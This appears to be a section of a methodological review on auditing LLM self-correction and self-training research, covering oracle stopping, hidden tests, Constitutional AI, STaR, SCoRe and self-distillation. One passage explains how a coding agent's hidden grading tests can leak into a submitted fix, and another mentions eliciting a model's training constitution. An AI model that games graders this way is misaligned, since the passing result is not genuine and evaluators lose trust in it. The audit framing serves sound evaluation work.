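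Later papers often compare methods that use the same number of samples but different amounts of computation. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, sample eight solutions, take each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and then vote. On MATH-500, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method and 29.4% with a plain vote over eight solutions. But the method makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls to the model, while the plain vote makes 8. Bilal and colleagues state that they did not scale voting up to the same amount of computation.

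They do give a reason to expect voting to level off. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the number of distinct lines of reasoning grew only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. This makes their claim plausible, although it measures the variety of the reasoning and not the accuracy of a larger vote. Their experiment removing only the critique step is more informative about self-criticism. The same model still scored 55.6% without it, so the written critique accounts for about 2.4 points of a gain of almost 29.

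A matched comparison should count generated tokens if possible, because a critique with the whole solution in its prompt takes more compute than a fresh short answer. Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that papers on self-correction often lacked strong baselines of this kind, and the problem has persisted.

### Which tests a coding agent can run

Programmers routinely run tests as they work, so stopping when the tests pass can be realistic, depending on where the tests come from. Visible tests come with the task, so anyone using the system would have them. Self-written tests are ones the model writes from its reading of the task. Hidden tests belong to the benchmark and are meant for grading the final program. Ending the loop when the hidden tests pass is oracle stopping, even though a program executor does the checking.

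In Reflexion's programming experiments, the model writes its own tests, a program discards any that are not valid code, and the loop runs up to six of the rest. The hidden tests are used only to grade the program that the agent finally submits, so Shinn and colleagues could legitimately report the score as pass@1. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

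They tested the parts of the method separately on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and with tests and notes it solved 68%. With tests but no notes, the score stayed at 60%, so the signal from the tests was not enough by itself. With notes but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent could no longer tell when to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. The mathematics experiments showed the same pattern, but here the signal that prevented the damage came from tests the model had written.

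Self-written tests can be wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1% and GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues blame tests that accept bad programs. Of the MBPP programs that passed the self-written tests, 16% were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. But when the tests accept a wrong first program, the agent leaves it unchanged, so this error can limit the gain but cannot push the score below the starting point. Unless the drop is random variation between runs, it must come from tests that reject a correct program, which the agent then breaks. The agent had many chances to do this, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the self-written tests were correct.

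Researchers disagree about Self-Debugging, an earlier method that shows the model the results of running its program. Shinn and colleagues object that it relies on ground-truth tests, so its results should not count as pass@1. Kamoi and colleagues class it as fair because a code interpreter could not easily have improved the first attempt directly. The objection is about the tests, while the defence is about the interpreter, which is available to everyone even though the tests may not be. The agent may use a few example tests if the task statement includes them, but if the same tests also make up most of the final grading, stopping once the program passes them amounts to stopping on the known answer.

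Later coding agents usually work inside an existing software project, where they can run the stored tests and write new ones. A programmer using the agent would have both kinds of tests too. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports, follows this arrangement and runs the tests that grade a fix only after the agent has finished. An audit should check that these hidden tests did not influence the submitted fix. They become an oracle if the agent can submit repeatedly and see its score, if the surrounding program restarts the agent after each failed grading, or if the researchers generate several fixes and use the hidden tests to pick one.

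### Whether newer models correct themselves

The experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are three years old, and current models have had far more training in reasoning. Stav and colleagues offer the best evidence on what has changed. They tested five recent models without any outside feedback and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing those counts by the numbers of wrong and right first answers gives R and H.

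On the logic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 73% of its wrong answers and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. The model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a list of clauses, and it could check its solution clause by clause. So a method can keep every correct answer without using an answer key, and an auditor who sees this result still has to look at the stopping rule before concluding whether the method used one.

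Gemini 3 Pro also corrected itself on harder reasoning tasks, slightly raising its accuracy on the open-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 80.9% to 82.3%. It repaired about 9% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 0.5% of its right ones. At that starting accuracy, the condition requires the first rate to be just over 4 times the second, and it was about 19 times.

Some other gains are weaker evidence of a model's judgement. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%. It changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong answers, but accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. If every question had five options, random guessing would also score 20%, so changing answers at random could have produced a similar gain.

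The gain from revision seems to depend mostly on what the model can check. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how easy an answer is to verify, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (rank correlation 0.65). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations. But they did not compare revision with a majority vote, so the second check is still unresolved for all of these results.

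Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) raise a different problem in *The Calibration Floor*. A grading program extracts the final answer from the model's text and normally marks the response wrong if it can't find one. Suppose 20 of 100 responses reach the length limit before giving an answer, and the model's second responses complete 15 of them correctly. Accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, although the model has not changed any answer it had already given.

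They separated such cases from those in which both answers were readable. In 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability had a larger effect than changes in the answers themselves. When they ran eight combinations with two sets of prompts, the apparent effect of revision switched from harm to benefit, while the effect among readable answers stayed small. The pattern also appeared in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, where revision seemed to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points but the net change among readable answers was zero in all five tests. These tests are weak evidence by themselves because a large share of the first answers in each was unreadable.

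Finishing an incomplete answer is useful, but it does not require the model to notice a mistake. Incomplete answers could also affect the older negative results, since a revision that runs out of space looks as if it spoiled the original answer. Any count of repaired and spoiled answers should therefore exclude pairs in which the grader could not read the original or the revision, or report them separately.

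*AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark for sudden changes of direction in a model's reasoning, still describes unaided correction as unreliable, which seems right outside easily checked tasks. It also distinguishes between never coming up with a better answer and coming up with one but not adopting it, two failures that a final score would merge.

Models that reason at length before answering are also harder to check, because they can fix errors before they give their first answer. Comparing their first and second answers misses those corrections, which Stav and colleagues suggest as one explanation for Gemini's small gains. The correction inside the first answer may be real and valuable, but the model may have learned it by training on known answers, as in SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach revision. In that case, those answers belong in the inventory under training.

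### Feedback that exists in real use

A common reply is that deployed systems usually get outside feedback, such as compiler errors, search results, exact calculator output and user complaints. Huang and colleagues agree, and recommend using outside feedback wherever a valid source exists. Kamoi and colleagues also found that revision works well on tasks with reliable external feedback. On this view, an experiment with oracle stopping reasonably estimates what a system could achieve with a very good checker.

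The reply is sound as far as it goes, and the arithmetic shows how far that is. Suppose a checker flags a share W of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones, and the model revises only what the checker flags. As Chen and colleagues show, the change in accuracy is then

(1 − A) × W × R − A × F × H.

Unaided revision of every answer corresponds to W = F = 1, and oracle stopping to W = 1 and F = 0. Real checkers fall between the two. In the example that started at 76%, a checker that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would raise accuracy to about 79.1%, more than half of the gain from oracle stopping, if R and H stay the same for the flagged answers. If the checker flagged half of the right answers instead of 10%, accuracy would barely change from 76%.

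An oracle-stopped score can therefore serve as an upper limit for a given number of rounds, provided that the paper presents it as one. To predict performance in use, researchers need to run the loop with the actual checker, or at least measure how often that checker accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Compilers and test suites are well suited to be checkers, but comparable ones are harder to find for essays or advice.

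The most common source of feedback is probably the user, who can reject an answer and ask for another. A user who recognises a right answer on sight can serve the same function as the answer key. A system that improves with this feedback is a useful product, but it is the user who finds the errors.

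## Checking critique and revision for instructions the first attempt never had

A revision loop can receive outside help even when no answer key, test suite or user checks its answers. The person who writes the critique prompt may include requirements that the first prompt left out. If an editor asks for a summary and mentions a 100-word limit only after reading it, the writer will shorten it, but this does not show that the writer can find faults in a draft.

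A requirement that appears in the critique or revision prompt but not in the first prompt is a supervision signal. Replacing correct answers with wrong ones would not reveal it, because that test changes only the answers. An auditor has to compare the critique and revision prompts with the first prompt.

### Self-Refine and the word "all"

Self-Refine, a method from 2023, uses a single model, three prompts and no training. The model writes a draft in response to the first prompt. The second prompt contains the task and the draft, and the model responds with feedback. The third adds that feedback, and the model writes a new draft. The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. Because the model writes all of the feedback, this is intrinsic self-correction as long as the three prompts describe the same task.

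In one published test of critique and revision, the model received 20 to 30 words, called concepts, and had to write coherent text that used all of them. Revision raised the score, the share of concepts that appeared in the text, from 44.0% to 67.0%. But Huang and colleagues found that the first prompt never clearly asked for every concept. It gave ten examples and then a new list. The examples that they reprint have only five concepts each, with a one-sentence answer. Given 30 concepts, the model also wrote one sentence, which contained 16 of them. The feedback prompt then asked which concepts were missing, which was the first clear sign that the text should include them all.

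Huang and colleagues wrote a new first prompt that told the model to write a paragraph including "ALL" of the concepts, then ran the loop again.

| First prompt | First answer (1 call) | After revision (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Rewritten by Huang and colleagues | 81.8% | 75.1% |

The last two rows come from the same version of GPT-3.5, so they make the fairer comparison. Revision added 8.1 points to the answers from the original prompt. Rewriting that prompt added 28.8 points without any revision, and revising the new answers lowered the score by 6.7 points. Perhaps the model dropped some concepts while adding others, but the experiment did not test for a cause.

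The new prompt also specified a paragraph instead of a sentence, which left more room for the 30 concepts, and the version in the paper omits the ten examples. The experiment therefore shows that a casually written first prompt can beat the whole loop, but not how much of the 28.8 points came from the word "all". The score doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so a full audit would also compare the quality of the writing.

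How much a weak first prompt matters depends on the claim. It undermines any claim that the model improved its best first attempt, and Kamoi and colleagues flag Self-Refine for this weakness. If the claim is that the final output is better than what other methods produce, the method can start from any draft, but the comparison must then include a good single prompt, which Self-Refine did not beat on this task.

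### Moving the requirements and running again

The auditor lists every property requested in the critique prompt, the revision prompt and their worked examples, then adds any that are missing from the first prompt, in the same words where possible. A question about a draft has to be rewritten as an instruction, so "Which concepts are missing?" becomes "Use every concept." Permissions should be added too, so if the revision prompt allows a longer answer, the first prompt should as well.

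The auditor then runs the loop from both the original first prompt and the fuller one with the added instructions, and records the scores before and after revision. The difference between the two unrevised scores is the effect of the added instructions. The effect of revision is the change in score when the loop starts from the fuller prompt, and only this change is evidence of self-correction. Papers usually report the change from the original prompt, which can combine the two effects.

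Huang and colleagues ask researchers to put equal effort into both prompts, and auditors should do the same. Someone who tries 20 first prompts and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test answers to choose it, so auditors should choose the wording using separate problems.

Revision can still do better in this comparison, because a model may overlook one requirement among many and notice the omission on a second reading. The second pass then contributes something that the instructions alone did not, but a fair test must still give the single-prompt method the same amount of computation.

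### Constitutional AI, stage by stage

The critique step in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) also includes instructions that the first prompt lacked, but here the difference is part of the design. The method is meant to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without collecting human labels of harmful outputs.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" starts with a model that was trained with human feedback only to be helpful. Its prompts are 42,496 conversation openings that crowdworkers wrote to try to provoke a harmful reply, plus 140,335 more that a pretrained model generated. The helpful model answers each one with no instruction to avoid harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

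The critique introduces the new requirement. A program picks one of 16 principles at random, each consisting of two instructions. The first is to identify what is harmful, unethical or otherwise objectionable in the model's answer, and the second is to rewrite the answer without those faults. Five worked examples show the model how to do this. The model critiques and revises its answer four times for each prompt, and the program picks a principle at random again each time.

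The researchers then pair each original prompt with its revised answers, leave out the critiques and principles, and fine-tune a pretrained model on these pairs and on ordinary helpful answers. The new model learns to give on its first attempt the kind of answer that the earlier model gave only after reading the requirement.

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one and not a stronger outside model, picks the better answer according to one of 16 further principles. Its probabilities for the two options become the label. The researchers combine these harmlessness labels with helpfulness labels from people and train a preference model on the mixture. The preference model's scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

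| Point | People supplied | Models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 prompts | 140,335 prompts |
| Critique and revision | 16 principles and five worked examples | Critiques and four revisions per prompt |
| Harmlessness preferences | 16 principles and worked examples | 182,831 labels |
| Helpfulness preferences | 135,296 labels | None |
| Adjustments to the method | Researchers' judgements of outputs | None |

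People therefore supplied about 43% of the preference labels, all about helpfulness. The abstract is correct that the training used no human labels identifying harmful outputs, but it goes too far in calling the list of principles the only human oversight. The introduction also mentions the worked examples, and the discussion mentions the helpfulness labels.

### Specification and verdicts

The table contains two kinds of human input. A *specification*, such as a principle, describes what is wanted in any output. A *verdict*, such as a preference label, is a judgment of one output. People write a specification once, but they have to give more verdicts as the number of outputs grows. On average, each of the 16 comparison principles guided about 11,400 labels. An inventory should therefore include each specification in full and the number of verdicts.

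Worked examples contain some of both. In one of the five, the critique of an answer about Mercury's orbit points out a doubtful date and a wrong theorem. Some examples for the feedback model include hand-written reasoning that ends by choosing between two specific answers.

Human judgements also changed the specification and so influenced the final model, although they are not counted as labels. When Bai and colleagues trained the model for too long, it became harsh or added stock reassurances that the user was valued. They reworded principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and judged from the outputs that this helped. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, they also limited its stated confidence to 40–60%, which worked better than 20–80%.

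### Compressed supervision or less labelling

A constitution can look like compressed human supervision, since people choose the direction in which the model changes. Bai and colleagues expect that the same method could give a model a different tone or persona, and they warn that it could make harmful systems easier to train. An auditor could test whether the principles supply the direction by reversing them, much as reversing a judge's verdicts tests the judge, and checking whether the trained model becomes more harmful.

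The 16 comparison principles come to about 2,200 characters. At roughly one bit per character, a common estimate for English, they carry about 2,200 bits, while 182,831 human labels could carry up to 182,831 bits. The principles can be this short because the model has already learned a lot about what people consider harmful. For example, one principle is to choose the answer that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi, which would be useless for a model trained on no text about either man. Using more principles also had no significant effect on the revisions' harmlessness scores. This suggests that much of the information came from human writing in the pretraining data, and that the principles mainly determined which part of it the model used.

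The other reading is that a constitution sharply reduces human labelling. The counts support this for harmlessness, since no person labelled any of the 182,831 comparisons. It is less certain that the AI-generated labels are as good as human ones. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The human labels used for training were collected earlier, when workers were asked only to choose the more harmless answer, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasiveness.

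This is the same problem as in Self-Refine, except that the requirement applied in the final test was missing from the instructions for the older human labels rather than from the first prompt. A fair comparison would use new human labels collected under the new instructions. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that a constitution can replace human harmlessness labels, but weaker evidence that model labels are better.

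Both readings are compatible, because one is about where the guidance comes from and the other is about how much work people do. It is accurate to say "trained without human harmlessness labels, using principles that people wrote", but inaccurate to shorten this to "trained without human supervision".

### How much the self-criticism contributed

The paper also calls its method self-improvement, so it matters how much the model's own critiques contributed. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones made only minor improvements. These results suggest that the instruction to remove harmful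 content mattered more than the model's diagnosis of its own answer.

Bai and colleagues compare revisions with first answers from a model that had not seen the principles. They don't compare them with first answers from a model given the principles, as the audit procedure requires. Kamoi and colleagues list these revisions as intrinsic self-correction, which fits because the feedback comes from the model itself. But their own standard for a best-possible first attempt would require giving the model the principles at the start.

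If giving the model the same instructions on its first attempt produced equally harmless answers, developers could replace nine model calls per prompt (one answer, four critiques and four revisions) with one. They would still not need human harmlessness labels, which is the method's main practical benefit. If revision still made answers more harmless, the case for calling it self-correction would be much stronger.

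Models may be better at this than at correcting mathematics because, as Huang and colleagues point out, they can often recognise an inappropriate response even when they struggle to find an error in their own reasoning. The helpful-only model could probably recognise harmful advice from the start, but it had not been prompted or trained with feedback to avoid giving it.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2025–2026

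Anthropic now trains its Claude models with a much longer document than the principles from 2022, which fill a few pages. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026 and that it runs to more than 35,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words.

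*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) lists producing synthetic data and ranking responses among the constitution's uses in training. These broadly match the two stages of the original method, which used principles to guide revisions and then comparisons. The new constitution relies more on general principles than on rigid rules, but it keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make biological weapons.

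In late November 2026, Anthropic still described *Claude's Constitution* as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and said that all other training and guidance should agree with it. The document applies to the general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text.

Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to the document, as did several Claude models. Part of the specification may therefore have come from earlier versions of the system it now helps train, and an inventory should record this. The inventory would also need the number of human and model verdicts used in training, which a statement of values does not provide.

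If a model was trained on a constitution, a critique with instructions to be honest or avoid harm may add nothing new, because the model already had those instructions in its weights at the first attempt. Opus 4.5, for example, could recite its constitution without having it in the prompt. A critique that includes a word limit or a list of required concepts still adds information, and those are the requirements an auditor would move into the first prompt.

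## Checking training loops for answer keys

Training can store information about correct answers in a model's weights, where an auditor who looks only at the finished model's prompts won't find it. In many training loops, the model writes all of the training text, and an answer key is used to select which text to train on. A paper can truthfully call such data self-generated, so an auditor has to check how the data was selected as well as who wrote it.

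### STaR: a filter and a hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described the best-known loop of this kind. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the 9,741 training questions of CommonsenseQA, with their known answers. Their prompt contained ten questions with worked reasoning. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every training question.
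2. A program keeps the reasoning that ends in the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the correct option in the prompt, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning arrives there, the program keeps it and deletes the mark, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-J on everything the program kept, and the tuned copy starts the next round.

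STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%, almost matching a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was 30 times larger. Much of that gain could have come from the answer key alone, since GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned on the known answers without any reasoning. The self-written reasoning added the other 12.5 points. On GSM8K, scores were far lower, but the reasoning accounted for a larger share of the gain. GPT-J started at 3.1% and reached 5.8% when trained directly on the answers and 10.7% with STaR.

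The answer key is used in steps 2 and 3, and the hint in step 3 carries more information. A pass/fail verdict on one attempt carries at most 1 bit, while marking one option in five carries up to 2.3 bits. Hints also provide training data for questions the model can't yet solve, while filtering provides none. Hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, but made little difference on GSM8K. In a test on addition, a single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

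The filter compares only the final answer with the key, so a random guess at a five-option question passes 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts to find more correct answers, more bad reasoning passed the filter and the trained models were worse.

Training only on correct solutions approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A method described as "filtering" and one described as "rewarding" may therefore use the same information, so an inventory should treat them alike.

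### SCoRe: self-generated text, checked answers

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes SCoRe, a method used to train Google's Gemini models to revise their answers. The abstract says that SCoRe uses "entirely self-generated data", while the setup section says that training assumes an oracle reward, which compares each response with the correct answer. Both statements are accurate, because "self-generated" refers to the text the model trains on, not the reward.

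In training, the model answers a problem, reads a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error, and answers again. A program marks both answers, using the answer key for mathematics and test cases for code. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of

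α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. A revision that repairs an answer gains α, and one that spoils an answer loses α. The key thus tells the training process which revisions helped, as well as which answers were right. Kumar and colleagues added the two stages because ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that gave a good first answer and then left it alone.

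The SCoRe paper reports that its method improved self-correction by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 points on HumanEval. The table gives the underlying figures as percentages of all problems.

| | MATH, before | MATH, after | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 52.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Second answer correct | 41.4 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
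| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Net effect of revision | −11.2 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +12.2 |

A second attempt at a MATH problem used to lower accuracy by 11.2 points and now raises it by 4.4. The headline figure of 15.6 is the difference between the two, so reading it as the gain from a second attempt overstates that gain by more than a factor of three. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, by contrast, corrections accounted for about 7 of the 9 points.

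Some of the improvement on MATH also has little to do with revision. When Kumar and colleagues used the reward to train a model on single answers, its accuracy reached 61.8%. SCoRe's second answer, trained with the same answer key, was 2.6 points better but required two answers per problem instead of one. Revision still helped when both methods used 32 solutions per problem. Voting over independent solutions gained 7.4 points, and using some of the 32 for revisions gained 10.5.

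### Autonomy in training and in use

The finished SCoRe model revises its answers without an answer key, and the instruction to revise does not reveal whether the first answer was right, so this is intrinsic self-correction by the strict definition. Training on known answers has adjusted the weights so that the model is more likely to change solutions that resemble its past mistakes and to leave others alone. Students similarly learn to check their own work in an exam by practising with the answers at the back of a textbook.

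So a model trained with SCoRe corrects its answers without feedback, but it needed feedback during training to learn how. Oracle stopping on GSM8K, by contrast, involves no training but needs the answer key for every new question.

Autonomy in use matters most to someone deploying a model, while autonomy in training matters most to someone forecasting self-improvement. The supply of known answers limits self-improvement less if the skill a model learns from them transfers to problems without an answer key. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to revise code on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. The skill carried over to the new problems, but both benchmarks consist of short Python programs with tests, so the experiment gives little indication of whether the model would also get better at revising a legal argument.

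SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), gives the model more control over its training by having it write a *self-edit*, a set of training data and settings for updating its own weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but SEAL limits it to data and settings.

One SEAL experiment used ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 15 self-edits, which are instructions for its own training. The researchers applied each one to a separate copy of the model and tested whether that copy solved the new grid. They then trained the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones. The model proposes how to study, but the researchers use each puzzle's known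 solution to determine which proposals to reinforce.

After this training, 29 of 40 self-edits for unseen puzzles (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before it. The test was small, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles. The researchers had also picked puzzles that a small model could solve with the best update settings, and they needed the solutions to identify those puzzles. As with SCoRe, the finished model can work without the key. It needs only the example grids that come with each puzzle.

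### On-policy self-distillation

In STaR's third step, the model writes with the correct answer in its prompt, and the answer is then removed from the prompt for training. *On-policy self-distillation* similarly gives two copies of one model different information. The student gets only the problem and writes a response. The teacher, whose weights are frozen, gets the problem, a worked solution and the student's response. At each point in the response, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The worked solution is *privileged information* because only the teacher gets it.

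*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) gives the standard training loss, which is the average over all positions in the response of

KL( teacher's probabilities given problem, solution and response so far ‖ student's probabilities given problem and response so far ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. This method gives a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives one reward per response.

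The dataset includes a verified solution with a full derivation for every training problem, so an inventory of the supervision has to list those derivations. The obvious explanation for any gain is that the student learns the reasoning in them.

Most of these studies use Qwen3, a family of open models with an optional *thinking mode*, in which the model writes a long block of reasoning before its answer. Many experiments turn this mode on for the teacher copy and off for the student copy, so their predictions differ even if nobody supplies a solution.

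### Removing the solution from the teacher's prompt

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, separated these two differences. They trained Qwen3 students of three sizes on 3,200 mathematics problems, running each condition three times. Every teacher in the main comparison had thinking on. Half read the problem and its solution, and half read only the problem. The table shows average accuracy on five recent mathematics competitions, with the student's thinking off.

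| Model size | Untrained | Teacher read the solution | Teacher read only the problem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.67% | 8.51% | 9.87% | 1.36 points |
| 4B | 16.08% | 28.66% | 43.87% | 15.21 points |
| 8B | 18.35% | 36.07% | 44.67% | 8.60 points |

Students of every model size did better when their teacher had not read the solution, although the 95% interval for the smallest model includes zero. For the 4B model, the gain without the solution was more than twice the gain with it.

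Qiu and Agarwal attribute the large gains to the teacher's thinking mode. When the teacher, the student and the final test all used the same mode, students whose teachers had the solution scored below the untrained model at every size. The large gains at 4B and 8B appeared only when a teacher with thinking on trained a student with thinking off. The untrained 4B model scored 60.4% with thinking on, so a student that reaches 43.9% with thinking off may only have gained easier access to an ability it already had. They call this "reasoning arbitrage" but do not determine the exact mechanism.

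The teacher could use the solution to answer problems. On problems that the untrained model had failed all 12 times, the teacher succeeded in 41–64% of attempts with the solution and in at most 3% without it. It was much worse at finding mistakes, flagging only 13–26% of partial solutions that contained an error, even with the correct solution in its prompt. The solution also changed the teacher's token probabilities, but these changes did not reliably favour correct responses over incorrect ones. Apparently, a teacher can follow a solution to the right answer without producing useful feedback on the attempts it is given.

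### Other audits

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also found that the solution often added little. 8B students with a thinking teacher averaged 59.4% on mathematics with the solution and 60.3% without it, up from 35.6% before training. But the solution did help smaller students trained on mathematics, improving results on three competitions at 4B and on two at 1.7B.

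Thinking mode cannot explain every gain either. With thinking off for both copies, Shrestha and Tessier still raised the 8B student to 59.5% using the correct solutions, and to 67.6% using solutions to *other* problems. Qiu and Agarwal saw no lasting gain in this setting. Shrestha and Tessier trained for three times as many steps as Qiu and Agarwal, let the student write longer responses, and put a much lower cap on how much any one token could contribute to the loss. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

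Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, looked more closely at what the extra text does. They trained a 4B model with thinking off for both copies and varied only the text in the teacher's prompt. These are the student's scores on the AIME 2024 competition:

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.2% |
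| Correct solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
| That algebra solution with an error that changes its answer | 36.0% |
| Only the final answer to the same problem | 18.7% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| None | 1.2% |

Showing the teacher a wrong solution to an unrelated problem worked at least as well as showing it the correct solution to the problem at hand. The example seems to help by making the teacher write as if it were working through substantial mathematics, rather than by giving it the answer. Ichihara and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of a few points could be chance.

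In the last row, the teacher has the same weights, mode and problem as the student, so their predictions should be almost identical at the start, leaving the student almost nothing to learn. The collapse to 1.2% therefore probably comes from the training procedure itself, and a good example may help partly by preventing this damage. An auditor who compared only the first and last training rows would greatly overestimate the value of the correct solution.

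Studies that tested students with thinking on provide the best evidence that the right solution contributes something. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) found that a 1.7B Qwen3 student gained 1.8 points with no solution and 3.1 points with a polished one, so about 58% of the gain did not depend on the solution. The remaining 1.3 points were no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference text. For SmolLM3-3B, a complete reasoning trace added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end all the SmolLM3 students had fallen below the untrained model.

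Qiu and Agarwal also tested a modified method, Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. They turned thinking on for both copies so that a teacher without the solution would have no effect. Students finished 0.7–1.9 points above the untrained model, so worked solutions can help when used carefully. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this literature, argues that the more a hint presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorise it instead of learning from it.

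### What a disclosed key explains

The worked solutions are a supervision signal whether or not they improve the student. Finding them disproves a claim of autonomous training, but the auditor still has to find out what produced the gain.

A gain can still depend on outside supervision after the answer key is removed. A student whose teacher reads only the problem can meet the strict definition of a closed loop, but much of what it learns is behaviour that the starting model acquired earlier. Ichihara and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from stronger ones. Qiu and Agarwal also used GPT-5.6 to discard training problems with faulty answers or solutions, and the inventory should include that selection.

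### Three checks

The simplest check is to remove the answer key and keep everything else the same. In self-distillation, the teacher then reads only the problem. For a filter like STaR's, researchers train on randomly chosen solutions instead, keeping the number the same because a filter also changes how much data the model trains on. A reward like SCoRe's can't simply be removed, because no training signal would remain, so researchers have to replace it with random correct-or-incorrect verdicts.

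Another check is to *shuffle the key*. In self-distillation, the teacher gets another problem's solution, ideally one of similar length and on a similar subject. For filters and rewards on open-ended problems, shuffling the pass/fail verdicts works better than shuffling the answers. Almost no attempt would match another problem's answer, so the model would have nothing to learn from, while shuffling the verdicts keeps the pass rate the same. Shuffling verdicts among attempts at the same problem removes information about which attempts were right but preserves information about how hard the problem is. Shuffling them across all problems removes both kinds of information.

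The auditor can also *replace the key with majority votes*, using the model's most common answer to each problem as a pseudo-label. Zelikman and colleagues suggested this in 2022 as a way to run STaR on questions without answers. For self-distillation, a solution that reaches the majority answer can serve as the teacher's reference, and *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists such pseudo-solutions among the existing options. If the gain remains, it supports the claim that the method does not need known answers. If the gain also remains after the auditor removes or shuffles the key, it should not be credited to the information in the key, and the auditor should look for another cause, such as thinking mode or answer format.

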